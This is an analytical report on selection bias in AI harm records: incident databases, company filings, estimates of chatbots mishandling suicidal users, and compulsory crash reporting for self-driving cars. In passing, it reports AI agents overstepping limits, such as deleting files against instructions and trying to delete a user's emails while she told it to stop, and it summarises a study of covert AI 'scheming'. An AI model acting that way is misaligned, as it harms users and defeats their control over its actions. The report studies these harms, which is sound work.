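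A shocking reply from a well-known American chatbot will probably pass every stage. Suppose a student asks for help with homework and the chatbot tells him to die. He sees the harm immediately, and the chatbot's name is on the screen. He takes a screenshot, which serves as a record, and posts it because he is upset. The post goes viral, newspapers cover it and the company apologises. A contributor is then likely to read one of the articles, and the OECD's news feed is likely to tag them as about AI. An alleged harm to an identifiable person also clearly fits both databases' definitions.

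Suppose a lender outside the English-speaking world uses a credit model that gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes. A rejected applicant sees only a refusal and can't compare it with decisions about people elsewhere. If she suspects unfairness, she may blame a member of staff. The lender's employees could find the pattern in their records, but they have reasons to keep quiet, and the records may disappear when the lender replaces the model. If a local journalist wrote about unfair lending without mentioning AI, the OECD's feed would probably miss the article. Even if a contributor found the article, an editor would have to decide when the incident began and whether thousands of small disadvantages were one incident or many.

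The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance of passing a stage for a case that has passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Viral chatbot reply | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 30% |
| Attribution | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | 95% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 10% |
| Capture | 80% | 30% |
| Scope | 95% | 80% |
| All six | 59% | 0.1% |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it and gives the response propensity for each type of event. The chatbot reply is at most nine times as likely as the credit model to pass any single stage, but more than 500 times as likely to pass all six. If there were 50 such chatbot replies and 5,000 such credit models in a year, the database would gain about 29 entries for the chatbot replies and 5 for the credit models. A reader who counted entries would think the chatbot problem was six times as common as the credit problem, when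 it was actually a hundredth as common.

Even if contributors captured every published report about credit models, the database would grow only from 5 entries to 18, because nearly all the cases never reached publication.

### What the press and contributors select

Richards and colleagues caution that the AI Incident Database is neither complete nor representative. News organisations favour surprising and controversial events, and almost all of the database's reports come from English-language media. The OECD monitor can only include incidents that appear in its news feed, so it has many of the same gaps.

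One of 16 major technology companies was the developer or deployer in 35% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. Journalists probably pay more attention to a mistake by Google than to the same mistake by an unknown firm. But people also use Google's products far more, so the 35% can't show how much of the imbalance towards large companies comes from the press.

Sudden harms with an identifiable victim are also more likely to enter these databases than slow ones. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents. Only 5 incidents concerned employment, prices and other economic harms. One of those was an allegation that a company's hiring tools had secretly scored job applicants, who can hardly report scoring they don't know about.

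The database does include some slow harms, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. But that case ended with the government's resignation. A similar algorithm that caused less damage, or whose victims never found each other, might have left no public record.

When a few people do much of the editing, their interests also affect which incidents get in. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often incidents happen. Richards and colleagues suspect that seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system that police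 use to locate gunfire, may partly reflect the interests of a small team of editors.

Changes over time have the same problem. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in reports in 2022 to limited data collection rather than a fall in harm. They also found that coverage of robot accidents declined after 2018 as journalists turned to other subjects. The OECD monitor replaced its older sorting software with language models in November 2024, so comparisons across that date could be misleading until the OECD finishes reclassifying the earlier entries.

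One way to adjust for press attention is to divide the number of incidents by the number of AI news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's monitor, reports that incidents have risen in number but remained stable relative to all AI-related news events. This suggests that much of the rise comes from the growth of AI news. It doesn't show whether using AI has become more dangerous, because the ratio measures incidents relative to news coverage rather than use.

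The two databases can also give very different impressions of the same subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. That is 24 times as many from the monitor, which had only about ten times as many entries overall in spring 2026. Leftover duplicates and the interests of the AI Incident Database's contributors could each explain part of the difference.

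Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events both have missed. If one list has 100 events, the other has 200, and 50 appear on both, then the second list includes half of the events on the first. If it also includes half of all events, there were 400 in total. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. The two AI databases probably use many of the same news sources, so a famous event tends to be in both and an obscure one in neither. That would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

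### What developers, companies and users report

People other than journalists also write about AI's risks and failures, and they notice different things. Developers who share AI models on the website Hugging Face can describe the risks in a documentation page called a "model card". *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that only about 64,000 of 450,000 model cards had a section on risks in July 2024. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined those sections and found that about 85% had no substantive information. The remaining 9,668 cards were roughly 2% of all model cards. Many of them repeated the same text, and only 2,672 had unique content.

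In an earlier collection of cards, dating from 2022 or before, only 8% of risk sections lacked substance. Templates that insert a heading for the author to fill in may have caused the later increase, since the number of cards with real information more than doubled over the same period. Developers who took part in the *RiskRAG* study said that they usually concentrated on technical documentation and often overlooked risks, so the blank sections don't prove that developers were hiding anything.

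Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have less choice, because they must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these disclosures cover harms to other people. They studied 1,901 incidents involving a company that had made filings both before and after the incident. They assigned each incident to one of 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information, and checked whether the company's filings mentioned that type.

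For half of the incidents, the company hadn't mentioned the type of risk beforehand and didn't mention it in its next regular filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but the filings didn't mention that type of risk.

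Counting half of the incidents as covered is generous, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate results counts as disclosure of that type of risk even if the company never mentions the event. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned did fall from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but harms to society remained almost entirely absent from disclosures.

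The study measures how closely company filings match the incident databases, so it can't reveal harms missing from both. It also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Users notice things that neither journalists nor companies report. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for evidence of AI "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intended. They collected posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. They then narrowed them down:

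| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The 698 incidents include behaviour that was covert or against the user's wishes but not both, so many of them are not scheming by the paper's own definition. Incidents needed a score of at least 5 to be included, and 516 scored exactly 5, which allowed for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

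Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of these incidents. A coding tool that deletes files against instructions may cause its user serious trouble without getting news coverage. One case that seems to appear in both collections involved an AI agent that tried to delete a user's emails while she told it to stop. She was a director of AI alignment at Meta, which probably made the story more newsworthy. The event occurred in February 2026, and the database added it between May and July.

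Monthly incidents in the X collection increased 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while all possibly relevant posts increased only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject can't easily explain the rise in incidents. Several new AI agents came out during those months, so wider use of agents or better reporting by users could also explain it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations from a change in how the agents behave.

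Their sample also has gaps, because people on X are more likely than the general public to work in technology and many professionals can't share transcripts from work. The researchers believe the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than they found, although some of the screenshots could be fake or show ordinary mistakes.

Fraud shows how much the record of AI incidents depends on who is reporting. It was the largest group among the AI Incident Database's new entries in summer 2026, yet Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings missed 42% of fraud incidents. They also cite research comparing model cards with recorded incidents, which found that developers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. A developer listing ways the model might fail could easily leave out fraud, because the model may be working as designed when a criminal uses it. The victim, however,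 has a financial loss to report.

### The editors' reply

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. The database's editors did not set out to measure how common harms are. They took inspiration from reporting systems in other fields, including a public catalogue of software security flaws. Engineers consult such a catalogue to learn what can go wrong and why, and a few well-documented cases can be more useful to them than a representative sample.

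Richards and colleagues give the example of a researcher who studied the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and identified 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to the culture of the organisation. A hundred brief news reports of similar crashes might have added little. The editors have proposed recording repeated failures with the same cause, system and type of harm as "variants" of a known incident. This makes sense for a catalogue of lessons but would complicate any count.

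Atherton's search of the Kosovo press was also sensible by this standard. It gave one small country a disproportionate share of the new entries, but it recorded cases that international media had largely ignored.

This reply convincingly defends the database against the charge that its counts are unrepresentative, but it is less convincing as evidence that the database achieves its goal. The study of the pedestrian's death relied on detailed reports by official investigators, which most AI incidents never receive. The editors have tried to get explanations from the companies responsible, with little success. Richards and colleagues found only five official, voluntary statements by developers or deployers among the reports that editors had tagged as responses. The companies said they intended to learn from what had happened but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

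Selection also limits what engineers can learn from the database. They need at least a few good cases involving credit models, even if the number isn't proportional to the harm those models cause, and the six stages may remove them all. Paeth and colleagues consider harms spread across society among the most pressing and most difficult to identify. They also expect some information to remain missing even if the law required companies to report, because a company may not have kept adequate logs of what its system did.

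## Estimating how often chatbots mishandle conversations about suicide

Usually only the user sees a chatbot conversation about suicide, and they may never tell anyone about it. Incident databases therefore miss nearly all such conversations, even those in which the chatbot replies badly. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the number of conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

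### What the databases contained

They began with the AI Incident Database, where a language model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides, but only six of the 2025 entries concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three more described safety tests in which chatbots gave bad replies, and the other three were composite stories about a general problem.

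The model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry described. Its total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the composite stories account for almost all of the increase, one about chatbot characters designed to promote suicide and other harms, and the other about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the database counts point in the same direction as their estimate, but this is weak support because their estimate also relies on OpenAI's figures. Counting only individual cases, the total rose from two to six, and from one to three in the OECD's monitor, but publicity may explain part of the increase. According to PolitiFact, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven other parties sued in November over suicides and other mental health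 emergencies.

### From weekly users to mishandled conversations

No public source counts these conversations directly, so the researchers combined several partial ones. The most important, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so that would be almost 1.3 million people a week worldwide.

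The estimate has five steps:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users, which numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and fill in the other months along straight lines.
2. Multiply by 18%, the share of users who live in the US.
3. Divide by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75% to a little over 60%. This gives US users of all chatbots, about 34 million at the start and 243 million at the end.
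4. Take 0.15% of them for each week.
5. Multiply by the share of replies that were undesired, which the researchers put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The changes in the last step follow OpenAI's replacement of its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 in August 2025 and its update of GPT-5 in October. Working through the months with these inputs gives totals very close to the published ones:

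| Period | Conversations | Share mishandled | Mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

The number of mishandled conversations rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. But the 33% is an average of very different months. On these inputs, mishandled conversations peaked at about 600,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 by December, roughly the same number as in January 2024, although December had seven times as many conversations. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing whole periods hides a rise and reversal within one of them.

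### Classifying the trend

The researchers use the two trends, in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure, to give each problem a label:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

The researchers classify conversations about suicide as "Mitigating", which does not mean that the total harm fell. They decline to classify a problem when the evidence is too poor to establish either trend. AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake scams were left unclassified, partly because attackers do not report failed attempts, so nobody knows the exposure.

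To express their uncertainty, they also guessed that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, and then simulated many possible values. This gave weights of 59% on Mitigating, 32% on Unclassifiable and 10% on Escalating.

The simulation draws the errors in harm and exposure independently, although the harm total is the exposure total multiplied by the share of undesired replies. If the number of users is 30% too high throughout, both totals are 30% too high and the rate doesn't change. The fall in the rate therefore depends almost entirely on the shares of undesired replies (60%, 20% and 8%).

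### Failure rates from difficult tests

These percentages are the weakest part of the estimate. For ordinary use, OpenAI's announcement gives only a relative change, an estimated 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards, and no absolute failure rate. The absolute figures come from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which 77% of the earlier GPT-5 model's replies and 91% of the updated model's met the standards. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

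Failure rates could be far lower in ordinary use than on test prompts. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. On published sets of test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash's failure rate ranged from 0.4% to 11%, depending on the test. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found that users had been offered crisis resources in every case of suicide risk they identified. They also found three conversations in which users mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent and had not been offered crisis resources, or 0.38% of the conversations that a language model had flagged as possibly relevant.

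The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tests used the model without the app's separate safety system, and the study of real conversations checked whether crisis resources appeared, not whether the whole reply was good. Clinicians also never saw conversations that the automated checks missed, so Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. Still, the gap is a strong reason not to apply a failure rate from difficult tests to millions of ordinary conversations.

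If the real failure rates were a tenth of the assumed ones in every period, there would have been about 240,000 mishandled conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The rate would still have fallen by 45%, because overstating every rate by the same factor doesn't change the percentage decline.

However, the way OpenAI chose its tests could exaggerate the old model's failure rate more than the new one's. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in a random 10% of conversations. If a tester gives the new model 100 conversations in which the old one failed, the new model will fail in about 10. It will seem to have eliminated 90% of failures, although it is no better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built its tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so some of the measured improvement may come from this kind of selection.

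Other measurements show smaller improvements. Mental health experts who compared replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, while a fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% drop. If the share of undesired replies had fallen by only 52% from August onwards, to 29%, the 2025 total would be about 5.1 million, and the rate would still have fallen, but by much less, to 42%.

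The definitions also differ. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines. Some of those replies may have discouraged suicide but fallen short in another way, and Mengesha and colleagues would not want to count them.

### Errors in the number of conversations

The estimate applies one company's figures to every chatbot. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable data for Gemini, ChatGPT's largest competitor. Services that let people talk to invented characters could be worse, since they tend to agree with their users and are popular with teenagers, who feature in most high-profile suicide cases. If ChatGPT had improved as assumed while all other chatbots kept mishandling 60% of these conversations, the rate for 2025 would again be about 42%. This error mattered more over time because ChatGPT's share of use was falling.

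The user numbers are rough too. An estimate of 243 million weekly US users is close to the country's adult population, which was about 255 million in 2021. It probably counts many people more than once because they use several chatbots. PolitiFact put ChatGPT's share of generative AI traffic at about 71% in late 2025, and using that instead of 63% would lower the December figure to about 215 million.

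The assumption that Americans were always 18% of ChatGPT's users is also doubtful, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base. If the US share had fallen from 20% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, Americans' conversations would have grown 2.4-fold instead of threefold.

The 4 million and 12 million are sums of weekly user counts, not numbers of conversations or of people at risk. OpenAI counts a person once for each week in which they have at least one such conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide every week for a year therefore adds 52 to the total, and someone who does so five times in one week adds one.

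Finally, software has to find these conversations among billions of others, and even a low error rate can badly distort the count of something rare, as careless answers can in a survey. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning. The software detects 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of the other 999,000, or about 700 people. It therefore flags about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, but the true figure is 0.10% and almost half of those flagged are false alarms. If the software made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the same 0.15% would mean a true figure of 0.30%.

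OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases, but its announcement doesn't give the error rates needed to correct the 0.15%. OpenAI also published only one figure, in October 2025. The estimate uses that figure for every month from January 2024, so it can't reflect any change in how often users raised the subject.

### Why 2 out of 2.4 million is not a reporting rate

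The 2 database entries for 2024 were deaths, while most of the estimated 2.4 million mishandled conversations presumably did not end in death or injury. A single death may also follow months of conversations. Dividing the entries by the conversations gives about one in a million, but that ratio is not the share of cases the public hears about.

Calculating a reporting rate would require knowing how many deaths a chatbot's replies played a part in, and nobody knows that number. If there were 20 such deaths in the US in 2024, the database included 10% of them; if there were 200, it included 1%. Either would be a serious gap, but both rates are far higher than one in a million. Mengesha and colleagues avoid this mistake and use the database only to set a minimum for the harm. That minimum is so far below their estimate that it has almost no effect on the result.

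### Company figures are also voluntary

OpenAI chose to publish its figures, so they are subject to selection too. A company can avoid alarming headlines by not announcing that more than a million of its users a week may be suicidal. The technology newsletter Platformer welcomed the disclosure and hoped for updated figures within six months or a year to show whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI has since published more about some groups, including its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

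Companies also choose what to measure. In December 2025 Anthropic published three sets of results on how Claude handles suicide and self-harm, but no estimate of how often users raise the subject. The table gives the share of appropriate responses from Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages that clearly indicate risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
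| Longer simulated conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations from older models | 36% | 91% |

If Anthropic had published only the first row, the older model would have looked nearly perfect, but it failed almost two-thirds of the time on the last test. By design, each model in that test had to recover from an older model's replies, so the result doesn't show how often Claude fails in normal use. Users had also volunteered the test's conversations by sending them to Anthropic through a feedback button.

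Comparing companies is harder still. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit organisation, notes that the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what counts as an appropriate reply. Two companies could therefore publish different rates for identical conversations.

Better detection can make a company look worse by raising the rate it reports. If OpenAI's software went from finding half of all real cases to finding three-quarters, the reported 0.15% would rise to about 0.23% (ignoring false alarms), even if its users had not changed. In 2026 OpenAI described work to better recognise risks that become clear only over several messages or conversations. It had already warned that future measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

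Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, list several such problems with the safety figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as the number of accounts they ban:

- Companies that invest more in detection find more violations.
- The criteria for detecting and reporting violations may change over time.
- The totals mix harm that happened with harm that the company prevented, for instance by removing content.
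- Several users may report the same content, and each report counts.
- Some figures cover only one company or come from a reporting system in one part of the world.

Trout and colleagues faced these problems when they compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Their incident measure averaged four sources: the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's figures, Anthropic's figures and lawsuits. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' interest as well as on harm, much as the number of incidents in the database depends on press attention. In 2024, one bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links after a policy change made up over 80% of the content actions OpenAI took on its own initiative. Trout and colleagues left it out because it would have dominated that year's figure.

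They found that reported incidents relative to use fell by about 80% over the two years. When they removed sources one or two at a time, the ratio still fell clearly in 44 of the 45 combinations. This is good evidence that no single source produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the sources share. If people report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes ordinary, the ratio will fall even if AI is no safer.

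The size of the fall also depends on what the analyst counts and what the count is measured against. Over the two years, incidents in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% relative to companies' spending on AI models. OpenAI's moderation figures fell by 12% relative to ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025, though Trout and colleagues think better detection may have hidden a larger improvement in OpenAI's figures.

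### Estimating the reporting rate from repeat reports

To calculate what share of events people report, an analyst normally needs to know how many events happened. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) found a way to estimate the share without that total when several people can report the same event. They studied requests to New York City's parks department about problems with street trees. If a neighbourhood sends few requests, it may have few damaged trees or few residents who report them, and an analyst can't tell which from the number of requests alone.

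Repeat reports can. The first report establishes that a problem exists. From then on, the speed at which other people report the same problem indicates how quickly residents report such things. The simplest version of the estimate is:

**reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time watched after the first report**

Suppose the city watches 10 incidents for 5 days each after the first report and receives 25 more reports. That is 25 reports over 50 incident-days, or 0.5 a day for each incident, so the first report takes 2 days on average to arrive. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance that an incident lasting 3 days gets none is e^(−0.5 × 3), or 22%. For every 78 reported incidents of that length, about 22 others would go unreported.

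The analyst must leave out the first reports, because every incident in the data has one by definition. Including them would raise the rate to 0.7 a day and lower the unreported share to 12%. The analyst also can't use the timing of the next report to decide when to stop watching. Always stopping just before the second report, for example, would give a rate of zero everywhere. Liu and colleagues stopped when the city inspected or repaired the tree, or after a fixed period if it did neither.

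They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots or pavements, the average delay was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. When they compared smaller areas of the city, they found that some reported problems three times as fast as others, even after accounting for the type and severity of the problem.

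The researchers tested the method on damage from a tropical storm in August 2020, because they knew roughly when it had occurred. They sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' predicted and actual average delays had a correlation of 0.88. The correlation for individual incidents was only 0.20, so the method works much better for comparing types of incident than for dating a single one.

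The model also needed a correction because about 66% of incidents seemed unable to receive a second report. Some may have been personal requests, such as asking for a tree to be pruned, that nobody else had a reason to make. Repeat reports don't directly show how often people report such problems.

Many harms never reach the press, so this method's estimate of the share of incidents missing from the AI Incident Database is far too low, even though the database's editors group reports of the same event. One copy contained 6,787 reports of 1,405 incidents, or about 3.8 further reports for each incident. If those reports were independent, and unreported incidents stayed newsworthy for as long as reported ones, only e^(−3.8), or about 2%, of incidents would be missing.

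The calculation fails because news stories are not independent. When one newspaper reports that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, others often cover it because they read the first story. The 3.8 further reports measure how fast news spreads once it has broken, not how likely anyone was to discover the event. This copying makes the reporting rate look too high and the number of missing incidents look too low. Removing word-for-word duplicates would not solve this, because a journalist who rewrites a story and interviews new people still learned of the event from the first report.

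Private conversations pose a different problem because they have no second witness. Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not easily handle private incidents such as food poisoning or bed bugs in a flat. They consider software bugs a better fit, since many users can run into the same bug. A chatbot fault that gives thousands of people the same wrong answer would be similar, provided they complained directly to the company and had not read about one another's complaints.

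## Compulsory reports of vehicle crashes and AI incidents

OpenAI could choose whether to publish its figures on conversations about suicide, but since 2021 a federal agency has required companies that make or operate self-driving cars in the US to report serious crashes. A legal duty removes one kind of self-selection, the decision to keep quiet about a known event. But companies can't report events they never hear about, and somebody still has to decide which events count.

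### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, covers two kinds of technology in its Standing General Order. An automated driving system can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time.

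The order applied to 106 named companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Drivers and independent dealers have no duty to report. A named company must report a crash if it happened on a public road in the US, the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand, and the outcome was serious enough. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), sets these deadlines:

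| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

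The reporting period starts when the company receives "notice" of the crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

This version took effect on 16 June 2025 and reduced the paperwork. NHTSA replaced a one-day deadline for the worst crashes with the five-day one and introduced the $1,000 threshold. It now usually lets one company report for all the companies involved in a crash. Companies no longer have to update reports at fixed intervals when nothing has changed, or file a monthly report when they have nothing to report.

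The changes also mean that report counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable. If another driver gently bumped a stationary robotaxi, the crash was reportable in May 2025 but not in July. A fall in reports after June could therefore come from the new rules alone. In 2026, NHTSA declined to change the 30-second window partly because a change might make trends harder to compare.

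### Two makers with 100 crashes each

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly and warns readers not to treat them as representative of all crashes. Its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a maker whose cars automatically send it crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' reports, because it learns of more. NHTSA also hasn't adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or miles driven, because companies don't have to supply those figures.

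Suppose two vehicle makers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. The first has good telemetry and learns of 95, while the second depends on complaints and learns of 30. Both obey the law by reporting every crash they know about, but the first looks about three times as dangerous to the public.

Dividing by miles, the usual adjustment for exposure, would not solve this. If the first maker's cars drove 200 million miles with the system on and the second maker's drove 100 million, the true rates are 0.5 and 1 crash per million miles, but the reported rates are 0.475 and 0.30. The second maker's system crashes twice as often per mile, but it appears safer because its reported rate is more than a third lower.

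The problem is worse for Level 2 systems than for automated driving. Automated vehicles tend to have many sensors and to record and transmit a lot of data. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and their makers may hear of a crash only if an owner contacts them and mentions that the system was on.

The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla had filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker had filed more than 99, and nine had filed fewer than 10, even though Level 2 features were available on more than half of the new cars from several of the largest makers by the 2023 model year. Telemetry was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports.

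Leaving out every report that began with telemetry gives a rough test of how much telemetry matters. It removes about 2,000 of Tesla's reports and about 100 of everyone else's, and Tesla's share falls from 85% to roughly 56%. This overcorrects, since some owners would have complained about those crashes if telemetry had not revealed them first. Tesla's remaining share could mean that its drivers use the system more or that they crash more often per mile, but we can't tell which from the reports.

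### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 74 miles per hour on a highway in San Antonio, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Ford found out nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. Soon after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia. Ford learned of that crash about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators asked it for details.

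Ford then told NHTSA about both crashes, as the order required, but the five-day reporting period did not begin until someone happened to notify the company.

Ford's cars were already sending it data. The car in San Antonio was in two telemetry programs that Ford had designed to evaluate BlueCruise. One program's record ended about five and a half minutes before the crash and the other's ended six seconds before it. Neither program transmitted whether the airbags had deployed. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency feature called 911 and crash data went to Ford. Ford therefore seems to have received an automatic signal of that crash, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on, the fact that made the crash reportable.

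By December 2025, Ford had filed 35 Level 2 reports, at most two of which originally came from telemetry. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses some Level 2 crashes. The two fatal crashes were also unusually likely to come to light, because people died and federal investigators looked into them. If an airbag had deployed but nobody had been badly hurt, Ford might never have learned that BlueCruise was involved.

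### When a company reports nothing

Until June 2025, every named company had to file a report each month, even if only to state that it had nothing new. Now a company with no reportable crashes files nothing, so a missing report could mean that the company had no reportable crashes, didn't know about one, or knew about one and failed to report it.

An empty report did not establish whether a company knew of any crashes. Ford could honestly have left the San Antonio crash out of any report it filed in the first week. But an empty report showed that someone at the company had checked, and a company that wanted to hide a crash had to make a false statement to the government instead of doing nothing.

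Suppose 60 of the 106 companies have no crashes to report in a given month, and three others have crashes but fail to report them. Under the old rule, NHTSA would receive 60 empty reports and could call the three companies that had sent nothing. Under the new rule, it would receive nothing from all 63 and couldn't tell from the filings which three had crashes. NHTSA also compares the filings with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, which may reveal some omissions, but those sources miss many of the crashes that the companies miss.

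The strength of a true zero as evidence also depends on what share of its crashes the maker hears about. If a maker hears of 30% of its crashes and had three in a month, there is a 34% chance that it heard of none. For a maker that hears of 95%, the chance is about one in 8,000, so only the second maker's zero is good evidence of a month without crashes.

NHTSA estimated that abolishing whole categories of paperwork, presumably including the empty reports, saved 5,639 hours a year, or about an hour a week for each company. That is a real burden, but a one-line monthly declaration should take much less time.

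### Arguments over who must look for crashes

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests products, supports the order but calls its reliance on notice a significant weakness. A maker can avoid reporting by not collecting the data that would alert it to a crash. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any manufacturer that is technically able to receive data from its vehicles to identify crashes as well as report them. It also wants fewer redactions. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports argues that the account of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be secret.

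A duty based on capability would have covered Ford, but it could reward a maker for building cars that transmit nothing. In April, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to have telemetry that notifies the maker of reportable crashes. This would avoid the problem, because both makers in the example would learn of nearly all 100 crashes.

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports from the order, exclude minor damage, shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, and count business days instead of calendar days. It argues that the agency already gets information about Level 2 systems from other required reports and from owners' complaints. It also argues that a reporting requirement covering most new cars should go through formal rulemaking, with public comment.

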